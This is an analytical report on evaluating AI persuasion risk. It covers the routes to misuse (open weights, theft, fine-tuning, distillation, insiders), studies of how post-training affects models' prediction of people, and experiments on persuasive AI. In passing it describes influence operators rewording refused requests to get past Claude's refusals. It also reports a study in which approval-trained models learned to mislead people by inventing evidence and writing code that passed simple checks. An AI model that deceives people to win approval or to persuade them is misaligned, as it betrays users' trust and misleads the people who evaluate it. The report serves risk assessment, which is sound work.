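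Some open models have few safeguards to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyberattack or biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. If it complies as readily with requests to manipulate people, the released version is already close to a helpful-only model, and only a version tuned to persuade would show something new. Open models can also be very cheap to run. AISI estimated that 100 million tokens of a simulated attack would cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models. The same low prices would help a propagandist hold thousands of conversations at once.

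**Theft** has much less public evidence behind it. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report covers seven kinds of misuse, and theft of its weights is not among them, though a company might not notice or announce such a theft. The same report shows that capable thieves are active. Hackers whom Anthropic links to Russian espionage stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system, and criminals took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would be about that size. AI companies presumably guard their weights better than that provider guarded its data.

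Someone who stole a company's model might not get the base model. The deployed weights have to be on the servers that answer users, but the company can keep old checkpoints in storage that few people can access. A thief who had only the deployed weights would benefit from what the base model learned about people only if it survived post-training and the thief could recover it by retraining the deployed model.

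A customer of a **paid fine-tuning service** sends in examples, and the developer trains a private copy of the finished model on its own servers. The customer never sees the base model or the weights. The developer can inspect the examples, monitor the copy and shut it down, which it can't do once someone has downloaded the weights. These controls can fail, as Kowal and colleagues showed when they retrained GPT-4o through OpenAI's service. They may also miss a customer who breaks no obvious rule. If a company fine-tuned a model on its most successful sales conversations, a filter for violence or hate would not flag them. The developer should test what customers can make with its service, including from data that looks harmless.

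**Distillation** copies a model by training another model on its replies. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts that Anthropic called fraudulent sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day. According to ThePrint, Anthropic said it had disrupted such efforts by seven Chinese labs and that Alibaba aimed to improve its Qwen models. These are Anthropic's allegations, and it competes with the companies it accuses.

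A copy trained on the deployed model's replies learns from what that model is willing to write, so it has no direct access to knowledge that post-training has hidden. It could still learn much of the model's ordinary persuasive skill. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their own customers' live conversations to Claude and trained on its answers, which would give a model many examples of how to respond to real people. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* argues that illicit copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards and could be used in disinformation campaigns. If the lab that made the copy publishes its weights, anyone can retrain it. A developer could estimate this risk by training an open model on its own model's replies and measuring whether the copy becomes more persuasive.

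**Insiders** may have the widest choice of versions. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that building a powerful model and using it inside the company can endanger the public before any release. An employee who can only prompt a helpful-only model is limited to what it can already do, but company leaders and employees who can start training runs could make a persuasion-tuned version, perhaps from the base model. METR also argues that the public has a right to know what unreleased models can do. For example, if people knew that a company had a model that could produce any photorealistic image, they could be more sceptical of pictures they see. Knowing how persuasive an unreleased model is could similarly help people prepare for it.

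### What influence operations use now

The operations that AI companies have caught did not need this retraining. Anthropic found a French advertising agency using Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. A Turkish company built a platform with about a thousand fake accounts to influence politics in Malaysia. Both used ordinary finished models, and when Claude refused some of the Turkish platform's requests, the operator reworded them. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) likewise describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that the company banned.

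This evidence favours testing the deployed model, but it comes from companies that can see only their own customers, so it would miss someone running a retrained open model on private computers. The cases do suggest that these operators' main problem is reaching people, which a more persuasive model wouldn't solve. Most of the content Anthropic found had little or no real audience, and the widest reach came from state media outlets that already had listeners. A persuasion-tuned model would probably help those outlets, or someone who can start private conversations with chosen targets, more than it would help a fake news site with few or no readers.

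### The cost and danger of building one

A persuasion-tuned model creates the same risks of theft and insider misuse as a helpful-only one, and a thief would also get the persuasion training without needing the time, money or expertise to do it. OpenAI faced this problem with its biology and cybersecurity models. It kept their weights private and published only an outline of the training.

A developer can reduce the danger somewhat by training on harmless subjects, such as raising money for a charity, and deleting the model afterwards. But Wallace and colleagues note that training for a legitimate purpose can also produce dangerous skills, and someone could use a model that is very good at fundraising to commit fraud. The developer would still have to guard the model as carefully as any other dangerous version.

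Persuasion is also harder to measure than skill at hacking. An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously for *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) thought that it was difficult to assess before release and less clearly a danger than help with weapons or cyberattacks. That makes it hard to set a threshold, but even without one, a developer can run the same experiment with the helpful-only model and the persuasion-tuned one and report how much the training added.

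The result will depend heavily on the budget the developer assumes an adversary has. The user simulator that Naous and colleagues trained took about 900 hours of processor time, which would cost roughly $1,800 at an assumed $2 an hour. OpenAI's hypothetical adversary could spend more than 500 times as much. A developer that assumes too small a budget may wrongly conclude that the weights are safe to publish. If it assumes too large a budget, it may test a model that only a major AI company or a government could make, and either might already have a good model of its own.

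Results at several levels of adversary spending, perhaps $10,000, $100,000 and $1 million, are more useful than results at a single budget. A large gain in persuasiveness at the lowest level would be a strong argument against publishing the weights, because even a small political consultancy could afford to spend that much. To train a persuader well, an adversary would probably also need records of what changed real people's minds, which are much harder to collect than right and wrong answers to hacking challenges. Simulated people are a cheap substitute, but a model trained on them might only learn to persuade the simulator. The developer should state what data and how much money it assumed the adversary had.

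Even a generous budget won't reveal the full extent of a model's abilities. Under OpenAI's framework, any one round of testing gives only a lower bound on them. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some of gpt-oss's ability because they used fairly small datasets and simple tools. They also suggest that more pretraining might have added knowledge that their methods could not. A persuasion test would have the same limits, so a low score should count as weaker evidence than a high one.

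### Whether a closed model needs the test

A company that keeps its weights secure and doesn't sell fine-tuning can argue that it doesn't need to test a persuasion-tuned model. Nobody outside the company can retrain its model, so a helpful-only version with good prompts and tools shows the worst a user could get from it. OpenAI's 2025 framework takes roughly this position on the risks it still tracks, and that position is reasonable for deciding whether to release a closed product.

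It is less convincing as a guide to how secure the weights should be. A company can't know whether its model is guarded well enough until it knows what a thief could turn the model into. If a few thousand dollars of training made Gemini much more persuasive, for example, Google would have good reason to reconsider the moderate security it recommends at its manipulation threshold.

A test on a closed model could also give early warning of what people will be able to do with open ones. If open models follow a few months behind in persuasion, governments and social media platforms would have some time to prepare. But researchers could learn much of the same by retraining the best open model. This would be safer, since anyone can already download the weights, and a public body such as AISI could do it without a company's permission.

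Access to a closed model can also change after release. OpenAI's framework lists enabling fine-tuning and publishing the weights among the changes that can require a new assessment, but that assessment wouldn't have to cover persuasion. The case for testing a persuasion-tuned version is strongest just before either change, especially publishing the weights, because a company can close a fine-tuning service that turns out to be dangerous but can't recall published weights. For a model that stays closed, testing one version per generation would probably be enough, unless later post-training gives the company reason to think the model has become much more persuasive.

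## Does post-training hide what a model knows about people?

Among open models, the post-trained version usually predicts what people will do somewhat less accurately than the base model it came from. The difference depends heavily on the task and on how testers get the prediction from the model. The cause of the difference also matters when choosing which version to test, because someone who stole only the deployed weights could recover the base model's knowledge of people only if that knowledge survived post-training.

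### Predicting players in repeated games

The most direct evidence comes from a comparison that Shapira and colleagues published in March 2026. They tested 120 pairs of models, each a base model and a post-trained model from the same developer, on predicting 10,050 decisions that people had made in four kinds of repeated game. A model won a comparison if its next-token probabilities correlated better with people's decisions than the other model's did. Base models won 213 comparisons and post-trained models won 22.

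| Game | Human decisions | Base wins | Post-trained wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over a sum of money | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |

The persuasion game is the most relevant. In each of 20 rounds, a seller sends a buyer a message about a product, and the buyer decides whether to pay a fixed price for it. In most versions of interest here, the seller knows whether the product is good. The seller profits from every sale, whatever the quality, so in a single round a rational buyer would ignore the message. Over 20 rounds, though, the buyer can learn whether the seller lies, and the seller has a reputation to protect. People played the buyer without being told that the seller was a language model. The predicting model therefore had to work out when a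 person would believe an AI salesperson, which would be useful for manipulation. Base models had a larger lead when the seller knew the product's quality, and so could lie about it (29 to 2), than when it didn't (32 to 14).

The evidence is also weakest for this game. The researchers dropped a pair if either model put less than 80% of its probability on valid answers, or if neither model's predictions correlated with people's decisions at 0.3 or higher. In the persuasion game, these filters removed 84 of the 120 pairs, including every Llama, Gemma and Mistral pair and every model with more than 34 billion parameters. With no filters, base models led by 87 to 33. At two intermediate settings, the lead fell to 40 to 28 and 39 to 28, which could be chance. The margins within pairs were also modest. For Qwen2.5 32B, the correlation was 0.33 for the base model and 0.24 for the post-trained one,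 so even the base model's predictions accounted for only about 11% of the variation in buyers' decisions.

The result for all four games together is much more robust. Base models normally received plain text and post-trained models a chat layout, so the format could have caused the difference. But base models still won by 5.0 to 1 when both versions received plain text, and by 5.3 to 1 when both received the chat layout, which the base models had never trained on. Rewording the instructions made little difference in bargaining and negotiation, where base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons across ten wordings, including one that told the model to predict what a participant had decided. The persuasion game produced no usable pairs under the alternative wordings.

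The gap also grew with model size. In bargaining, the median difference in correlation was 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. It rose from 0.35 to 0.43 in negotiation and from 0.04 to 0.11 in the matrix games. This suggests that much larger frontier models would show the gap as well. Persuasion may be an exception, because the four largest base models had correlations of only 0.18 to 0.20 with buyers' decisions, lower than those of many smaller models.

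Shapira and colleagues put the odds of the overall result arising by chance at less than 1 in 10^40. Their calculation assumes that every pair is independent, but 32 of the pairs are Qwen models, which have much in common. The pattern also recurs across 23 model families, which is more convincing than the calculated odds.

### Where post-trained models predict better

In the first round of a game, before the players have any history, post-trained models beat base models by 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion, though the last two leads could be due to chance. From the second round on, base models won by 82 to 4 in bargaining, 56 to 1 in negotiation and 31 to 8 in persuasion.

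Post-trained models also did better on two sets of decisions with no history. They won by 57 to 14 on 2,416 matrix games that people played only once, and by 62 to 28 on 1,001 choices between two lotteries, such as a 60% chance of $10 or an 80% chance of $7.

Shapira and colleagues attribute this to the difference between how people should act and how they do act. In the one-shot games, people's choices correlated fairly well (0.62) with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The post-trained models' predictions were closer to that equilibrium than the base models' were (0.41 against 0.28). In repeated games, people bluff, retaliate and hold grudges, which the raters who guide post-training are unlikely to reward. The researchers conclude that post-training redirects a model's knowledge of people towards behaviour that people approve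 of. They argue that if training had simply damaged the model, it would predict worse everywhere.

That argument rules out general damage but not selective loss. Training could erase some of what a model knows about grudges while preserving or even improving its grasp of lotteries. The reversals are also less consistent than the totals suggest, since the base model did better on lotteries in all five Qwen pairs with 32 billion or more parameters. The one-shot result needs checking because the paper's appendix lists correlations below 0.2 for every model on those games, so a filter that removes pairs in which neither version reaches 0.3 should have removed them all. The table may contain an error, but until someone explains the discrepancy, the lotteries and the first rounds are better evidence for redirection.

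### A wider range of experiments

In May 2026, Binz and colleagues found a gap in the same direction when they scored models on the Psych-201 experiments by average −log *p* (lower is better). The best model they tested, the base version of Qwen2.5 72B, scored 1.557, equivalent to giving each real response a probability of about 0.21.

The researchers report the gap between versions as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Compared with their base models, instruction-tuned models were worse by 0.11, reasoning models by 0.14 and models trained to handle images by 0.07. These effects are very small, since psychologists usually call even 0.2 small. With normally distributed scores, a *d* of 0.14 would put the reasoning model's average error at only the 56th percentile of the base model's errors. But the base model did better in almost every direct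 comparison. Format doesn't explain the gap here either. The researchers ran every model without a chat layout because that gave the best results, and adding one made the instruction-tuned models even worse.

In Alibaba's instruction-tuned Qwen models, the gap grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models got better at predicting people. Heavier post-training is the obvious explanation, but these models all come from one company, and even the latest gap is small.

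Overconfidence may contribute to the gap between post-trained and base models in predicting people's choices, but it can't be the only cause. Suppose 70% of people choose an option and a post-trained model gives it a probability of 0.99. The model's top guess is right, but it is penalized heavily whenever someone chooses differently. If overconfidence were the only cause, post-trained models would name the most common choice as often as base models do. Binz and colleagues found that, on tasks with a fixed set of options, post-trained models also guessed correctly less often.

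The gap varies by subject, which makes it harder to draw conclusions about persuasion. The Decoder's news report on the study, *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*, gives average gaps of 0.18 for language judgements, 0.12 for reasoning and only 0.06 for economic games. Shapira and colleagues, however, found large differences in economic games. The two teams used different measures, and most of Shapira and colleagues' games included written messages between players, which might bring out the base model's advantage. Both teams used the same recordings of people playing repeated matrix games, so the studies aren't fully independent.

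Binz and colleagues also gave the models details about each participant, including age, gender, education and, where available, questionnaire scores. This changed the predictions by between −0.02 and 0.02, so neither version could make much use of the sort of profile a political campaign might buy.

### A contrary result from surveys

The main evidence on the other side comes from Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*. They tested 45 models on 20 datasets of surveys, moral dilemmas and other single questions, and asked how a whole group of people would divide between the answers. In simplified form, the score is

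*S* = 100 × (1 − distance between model and people / distance between an even split and people)

If people divide 70 to 30 and the model predicts 60 to 40, it scores 50 because its prediction is halfway between an even split and the actual one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a post-trained model, had the highest score at 40.8, while the best base model scored 15.9. Post-training raised the score of Qwen2.5 72B from 13.3 to 27.6. It generally raised the scores of models with more than about 10 billion parameters and often lowered those of smaller ones.

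Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers read the predictions. Hu and colleagues took token probabilities from base models, but had post-trained models state percentages in words, such as "Option A: 30%". For post-trained models, the stated percentages were much more accurate than the token probabilities. The two studies that favour base models used only token probabilities, so they may have underestimated what the post-trained versions know. Nobody in either team tested whether stated percentages would close the gap in repeated games. (The wording that told the model to predict a participant's decision still took the answer from its token probabilities.)

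The other part is the kind of question. *SimBench* leaves out anything with more than one turn, which is where base models did best. Even on single-turn questions, the benefit of post-training depended on how much people agreed. Across 13 pairs of models, post-training raised scores by up to 40 points where nearly everyone gave the same answer. The benefit shrank steadily as opinion became more divided and disappeared at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, which for a yes-or-no question is a split of roughly 76 to 24. On more evenly divided questions, the base model did better. A propagandist is more likely to target divided questions than ones where nearly everyone already agrees.

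Hu and colleagues separated two effects of instruction tuning. It raised the score by about 6.5 points directly, probably because the model followed the task better, and lowered it by about 1.7 points by making the answers less varied. A base model can therefore contain more information about the spread of human opinion and still score lower because it follows the task poorly.

The best models in *SimBench* often predicted answers to questionnaires on Machiavellianism and conspiracy beliefs less accurately than a guess that spread answers evenly across the options. These traits matter for manipulation, since a model that can't simulate a conspiracy theorist will have trouble tailoring messages to one. The paper suggests that training may discourage models from simulating such people. That is plausible, but the paper's breakdown by dataset covers only post-trained models, so it can't establish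 that the base models would have done better.

### How a reward changes a prediction

A formula from the theory of reinforcement learning shows how training for approval could produce much of this pattern. In training on human preferences, the model earns a reward *r*(*x*) for each response *x* and pays a penalty for moving away from the model it started as. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write the quantity to maximise as

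average reward − β × KL(*p*_new, *p*_base)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the price of moving. With no penalty, the best policy would be to give the single highest-scoring response every time. With the penalty, the best policy is

*p*_new(*x*) = *p*_base(*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*)/β) / *Z*

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, call the right-hand side *p*\*. Writing out the divergence between *p*_new and *p*\* gives

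β × KL(*p*_new, *p*\*) = β log *Z* − [average reward − β × KL(*p*_new, *p*_base)]

The term β log *Z* is the same for every policy, so maximising the bracket means minimising the left-hand side. It reaches its minimum of zero when *p*_new equals *p*\*.

Suppose a base model assigns probability 0.30 to a player retaliating after being cheated by a partner, and 0.70 to the player cooperating. Raters prefer cooperation, which earns one more unit of reward, and β is 0.5. Training then multiplies the weight on cooperation by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.39. The weight on cooperation becomes 0.70 × 7.39 = 5.17 and the weight on retaliation stays at 0.30, so the new probability of retaliation is 0.30/5.47, or about 0.05. If 30% of people actually retaliate, the model's average −log *p* worsens from 0.61 to 0.91.

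The same shift can also change which response the model predicts. If the base model had put retaliation at 0.60, the new figure would be about 0.17, and the model would predict cooperation from people who mostly retaliate. This would explain why post-trained models became less accurate as well as more confident.

In this account, post-training removes no information, because dividing the odds of cooperation by 7.39 restores the original prediction exactly. An outsider can't do this division without knowing the reward, but training the model on records of what people did would push the odds in the right direction.

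But a fixed bonus for cooperation can't explain everything. It would lower the predicted chance of retaliation in every situation while keeping the situations in the same order, so the correlation with people's decisions would fall only a little. In bargaining, the correlation for Llama 3.1 70B fell from 0.39 in the base model to −0.27 in the post-trained one, which tended to give higher probabilities of acceptance to offers that people rejected. The post-trained model could evidently still distinguish between offers, but it seems to have ranked them by something other than how people react, perhaps by what a sensible player ought to accept. That fits redirection better than erasure, provided that the reward varies with the situation.

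The formula also covers only one stage of post-training, and real training only approximates it. Instruction tuning, for example, trains a model to copy example responses and uses no reward. Training a model to handle images has little to do with approval, yet the loss that followed it was about half as large as the loss that followed reasoning training. Unless the image models had also had preference training, some of the loss probably comes from changing the weights at all, whatever the training is for.

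### Erased, hidden or redirected

There are three ways to read the evidence, and they make different predictions about retraining.

| Reading | What happened to the knowledge | What retraining on human data should do |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | The weights no longer contain it | The post-trained model learns slowly and stays behind a base model given the same training |
| Hidden but recoverable | The weights contain it, but normal answers don't reveal it | A little training, or just a better question, closes the gap, even on subjects missing from the training data |
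| Redirected | The model still uses it, but favours approved behaviour | A little training on real choices closes the gap, mainly where people depart from norms, and may cost the model some of its advantage on one-shot decisions |

Someone who steals a deployed model also gets any knowledge that post-training hid or redirected, because that knowledge is still in the weights, but not knowledge that post-training erased.

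The best retraining evidence concerns opinion polls. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained models on 3,229 American survey questions to predict how groups such as Republicans or Southerners split across the answers. They mostly used base models, but gave the chat version of Llama 2 7B the same training for comparison. The figures below are Wasserstein distances (lower is better), which measure how much probability has to move, and how far along the answer scale, to turn the model's prediction into the real result. The first survey covers new questions from the same polling organisation, and the second comes from a different one.

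| Llama 2 7B | First survey, before | First survey, after | Second survey, before | Second survey, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Chat | 0.308 | 0.109 | 0.383 | 0.148 |

An even split between the answers scored 0.178 on the first survey and 0.208 on the second. Before retraining, the chat model did far worse, and it often put most of its probability on one letter, such as "A". Retraining closed about 98% of its gap with the base model on the first survey and 85% on the second. It did this by training a small set of additional weights and leaving the original ones unchanged.

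This suggests that post-training did not erase most of what the model knew about people. Most of the initial gap seems to have come from how the chat model gave its answers. The remaining gap on the second survey could be a real loss of knowledge, or more training might close it. The experiment can't fully separate recovered knowledge from new knowledge, because the base model also improved a lot. It also covers only one small model from 2023, and opinion polls don't involve the retaliation and reputation that set the two versions apart in repeated games.

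Suh and colleagues found that the base model's predictions hardly reflected differences between people with different levels of education before further training. Afterwards they did, even for education levels that were not in the training data. A base model's score before further training can therefore also understate what someone could get from it.

Results for Centaur, a Llama model trained on an earlier and smaller version of the Psych-201 collection, support the same conclusion. Binz and colleagues found that it predicted people better on tasks it had never seen, with an average gain of 0.28 (standard error 0.10), twice the loss from reasoning training. Training on human data after pretraining can therefore make a model better at predicting people. The gain carried over only slightly to other material. In *SimBench*, Centaur beat its base model but scored 8.5, about half the score of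 the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Centaur was also trained from a base model, so its results are not evidence of how much of a deployed model's lost accuracy an attacker could restore.

There are some signs that post-training causes a lasting loss of knowledge. Naous and colleagues imitated chatbot users better when they started from a base model than from an assistant, which is consistent with the gap that remained on the second survey. Together, the results suggest that most of what a model knows about people survives post-training, but is partly hidden by the way the model answers and partly redirected towards approved behaviour, and that a small amount may be lost.

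A direct test would train the base and post-trained versions of one model on growing amounts of data from repeated games, then have each predict people's choices in a different game. If the post-trained version matched the base model after training on a few hundred decisions, it would be very unlikely that post-training had erased what the model knew about people. If it needed nearly all the data and still predicted less accurately, the base model would be worth guarding more closely than the deployed one. Neither Shapira and colleagues nor Binz and colleagues retrained a matched pair this way.

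### Helpful-only and frontier models

None of these studies tested a helpful-only model. The losses after reasoning and image training suggest that refusal training is not the main cause, so a helpful-only model probably predicts people about as badly as the finished assistant.

The comparisons that favour base models also used only open-weight models, since the leading companies don't release their base versions. They took each answer directly from the next token, without letting the model reason first. Reasoning might help a post-trained model recall that people hold grudges, but the little evidence available is discouraging. In *SimBench*, a reasoning budget lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 40.8 to 39.5, and more reasoning effort raised o4-mini's only from 27.8 to 29.0. But those tests used single questions and models from 2025, so reasoning could matter more over a long negotiation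 or in current models.

The gap between versions is also separate from how well a model predicts people in absolute terms. Across eight models, Hu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between *SimBench* scores and a test of broad knowledge and reasoning. A current frontier assistant may therefore predict people better than any open base model in these studies, even if it has fallen behind its own base version. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could measure the gap between their own assistants and base models cheaply, because the Psych-201 test data is available on request and the comparison needs no new participants.

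## Does knowing people better make a model more persuasive?

Base models seem to predict people somewhat better than the assistants made from them, at least in repeated games. This matters for a persuasion test only if better predictions make a model more persuasive. Experiments with real people suggest that they do, but they also suggest that current models are more persuasive than humans mostly because they produce more information.

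### Choosing the best of several messages

The simplest way to turn prediction into persuasion is to write several messages, predict the target's reaction to each, and send the one with the best prediction. If true effects and predictions both follow a normal distribution, the average gain over sending a message at random is

gain = *r* × σ × *m*

Here *r* is the correlation between the predicted and true effects, σ is the standard deviation of the true effects, and *m* is the expected maximum of a set of draws from a standard normal distribution, one for each message. For ten messages, *m* is about 1.54.

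Suppose the true effects of ten messages vary with a standard deviation of 2 points on a 100-point belief scale. If predictions correlate 0.2 with effects, choosing the message with the highest predicted effect gains 0.2 × 2 × 1.54, or about 0.6 points. If they correlate 0.4, it gains about 1.2 points. Doubling the correlation doubles the gain, but each extra message adds less than the last. With a correlation of 0.2, the persuader would need nearly 600 messages to match the gain from ten messages with a correlation of 0.4. A model can easily write 600 messages, so writing more of them can partly make up for poor predictions, provided the messages differ enough from one another.

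Shapira and colleagues found correlations of 0.33 for the base version of Qwen2.5 32B in the persuasion game and 0.24 for the post-trained version. If those correlations carried over to this example, the base model would gain about 1.0 point and the post-trained model about 0.7.

A model that is better at predicting how people's beliefs will shift may not be more persuasive. *The Hidden Puppet Master* reports correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5 between the belief shifts that leading models predicted and the actual shifts, but these compare different people in different conversations. A model could score well by recognising who changes their mind easily, which would not help it choose between messages to one person.

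### What made models more persuasive in the largest study

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) tested message selection on 76,977 British adults. Each participant talked with one of 19 models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations from their own earlier experiment to predict how far a reply would shift the person's opinion. They then had the persuading model write at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and sent the one that the trained GPT-4o predicted would shift it most. They also fine-tuned open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. The table shows how much each change added to the average shift in opinion.

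| Change | Comparison | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Newer post-training by the developer | GPT-4o from March 2025 against GPT-4o from August 2024 | 3.50 |
| Message selection, open models | Best of 12 replies against a single reply | 2.32 |
| Prompting for facts and evidence | Against a prompt that said only to be as persuasive as possible | 2.29 |
| Scale | Ten times the pretraining computation | 1.59 |
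| Message selection, developers' own models | Best of 12 or 20 replies against a single reply | 0.63 |
| Personalisation | With and without information about the person | 0.43 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | Open models with and without this training | 0.26 (could be chance) |

Predicting people's reactions makes a model more persuasive. Message selection raised the effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A gain of 2.32 points over seven replies is about a third of a point per reply. For twelve candidates *m* is 1.63, so a correlation of 0.4 would produce this gain per reply if the candidates' effects varied by only about half a point. On the same assumptions, the base model's extra 0.09 of correlation in the persuasion game would add about half a point over a whole conversation.

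The formula may also help explain why selection helped the developers' own models less. Hackenburg and colleagues think these models wrote more consistent replies. In the formula, more consistent replies mean a smaller σ, so choosing between them helps less. Someone who retrains a lightly post-trained open model might therefore gain more from selection than someone who uses a polished assistant.

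None of this shows that a base model would be the best predictor. The predictor here was GPT-4o, an assistant, with extra training on how real conversations turned out. (The study uses the word "base" for any version without persuasion training. Every model in it had at least learned to chat.)

Both pretraining and post-training contribute to persuasive skill. To isolate the effect of pretraining, the researchers gave open models of different sizes the same chat training, using 100,000 ordinary conversations. Among them, every tenfold increase in pretraining computation added 1.83 points. Larger models contain more information about people, but they also contain more about housing policy and write better, so we can't tell from this result which of these helped.

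Among models post-trained by their developers, scale had no clear effect on persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, both probably much larger models. Its gain over the earlier GPT-4o was also larger than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation, and they attribute that gain to post-training alone. If they are right, testing only the base model would have missed the largest gain in the table, as would testing each model only once.

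### The cost in accuracy

Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. An automated check that agreed well with professional fact-checkers rated 81% of the models' claims accurate overall. When the newer GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. Message selection lowered the open models' accuracy by about 2 percentage points. Imitation training, which did not make them measurably more persuasive, raised their accuracy by about 5 points.

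False claims may be a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. When the researchers told one large Llama model to use fabricated information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. AISI's summary of the study, *How do AI models persuade?*, suggests that a model trying to make very many claims eventually runs out of reliable ones and uses weaker ones.

Combining the most effective model, prompt and training moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among those who had disagreed at the start. In these conversations the AI made about 22 checkable claims, and nearly 30% of them were inaccurate. A developer that tests a persuasion-tuned model should therefore measure its accuracy as well as its effect on beliefs.

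### Insight or volume?

The comparison with expert persuaders gives the clearest evidence on whether models persuade better because they understand people. Across 18,978 conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers did, 5.6 points further than the best performers in a persuasion tournament, 5.9 further than professional canvassers and 4.6 further than elite debaters. In the charity experiment, talking to the AI raised the average donation from the £1 bonus by about 21 pence compared with a neutral conversation, and talking to a canvasser raised it by less than 7 pence.

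The researchers then held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. With these limits, its advantage over debaters who had trained against it fell from 4.1 points to zero.

This suggests that the advantage comes from volume. The limits cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by nearly 12 points each, while their sense of being understood fell by about 7. Techniques that depend on reading the other person did not work especially well for humans either. Most of the human persuaders' conversations relied more on stories, shared values or careful listening than on facts, and these were no more persuasive than the others. In the levers study, a prompt based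 on "deep canvassing", which starts by drawing out the other person's views, did worse than a prompt that simply told the model to be persuasive.

But volume doesn't explain all of the AI's persuasiveness. The slower AI kept about 70% of its original effect and was still as persuasive as a world-class debater. The coached debaters matched it with fewer than five checkable claims per conversation, so they presumably did something else well, such as choosing better arguments.

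The number of claims also seems to explain little of the gain from message selection, which added only about 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models' output. In the levers study, each extra claim went with about 0.3 points of persuasion, so the added claims would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. This estimate is rough, because the 0.3 comes from comparing prompts and may not apply here. Still, it suggests that the predictor mostly picked replies that were better for reasons other than having more facts. It may have learned what works on people in general more than what works on each person, since giving models personal information never added more than a point.

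*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested insight more directly, using a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. The persuader knows all the facts about the proposals, but the target knows only some. Revealing two particular facts wins the target over, while revealing everything makes the target choose a different one. A good persuader therefore has to ask what the target knows and wants.

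When the target was a strictly rational computer program, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 won only 6% of games, compared with 29% for human persuaders. The program answered questions truthfully but gave no information unless asked, and o3 tended to share facts before asking enough questions. When the researchers told o3 what information and preferences the program had, o3 won 65% of games.

Against real people, o3 did well without that help. It won 51% of games when people played a role with assigned values and 43% when they used their own values. Human persuaders won 34% and 37%, though the differences between them and o3 could be chance. When people used their own values, o3 asked fewer than one question per game about what they knew or wanted, and stated about five facts.

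A model can therefore persuade people without working out what they think, but knowing may have helped o3 a lot. When it could see what real people knew and valued, its success rate rose from 43% to 94%. The 94% comes from just 18 games, and the improvement was no longer statistically significant when Moore and colleagues relaxed their rules for excluding games. If the improvement holds up, it would still fit with the weak effect of personalisation in the levers study, because models in that study received people's opinions and details such as age and party, which are less useful than knowing exactly which fact someone is missing.

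### Misleading behaviour that training creates

The reason to test base models is that post-training may hide abilities. Post-training can also create new behaviour, in which case a test of the base model would understate the risk.

An early experiment seemed to show this happening by accident. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models on a reward meant to imitate human approval. The models answered questions about long stories or wrote programs, and people had a few minutes to judge whether each result was correct. After training, people approved the output 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although it was barely more accurate. They also accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 points for the stories and 18 for the programs. The models had learned to invent supporting evidence and write code that passed simple checks.

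Later work casts doubt on how far this applies to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the stories had been cut so short that the model usually couldn't have known the answer, and that the reward model never saw the stories. When they supplied the full stories and used a newer model that reasoned before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the reward no longer rose at the expense of correctness. They re-ran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study.

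The original result may therefore describe what happens when a model can't earn approval by being right. That is unusual in a well-run company's training, but a model trained to persuade is in a similar situation. If it is rewarded for changing someone's beliefs, it gets the reward whether or not the new beliefs are true.

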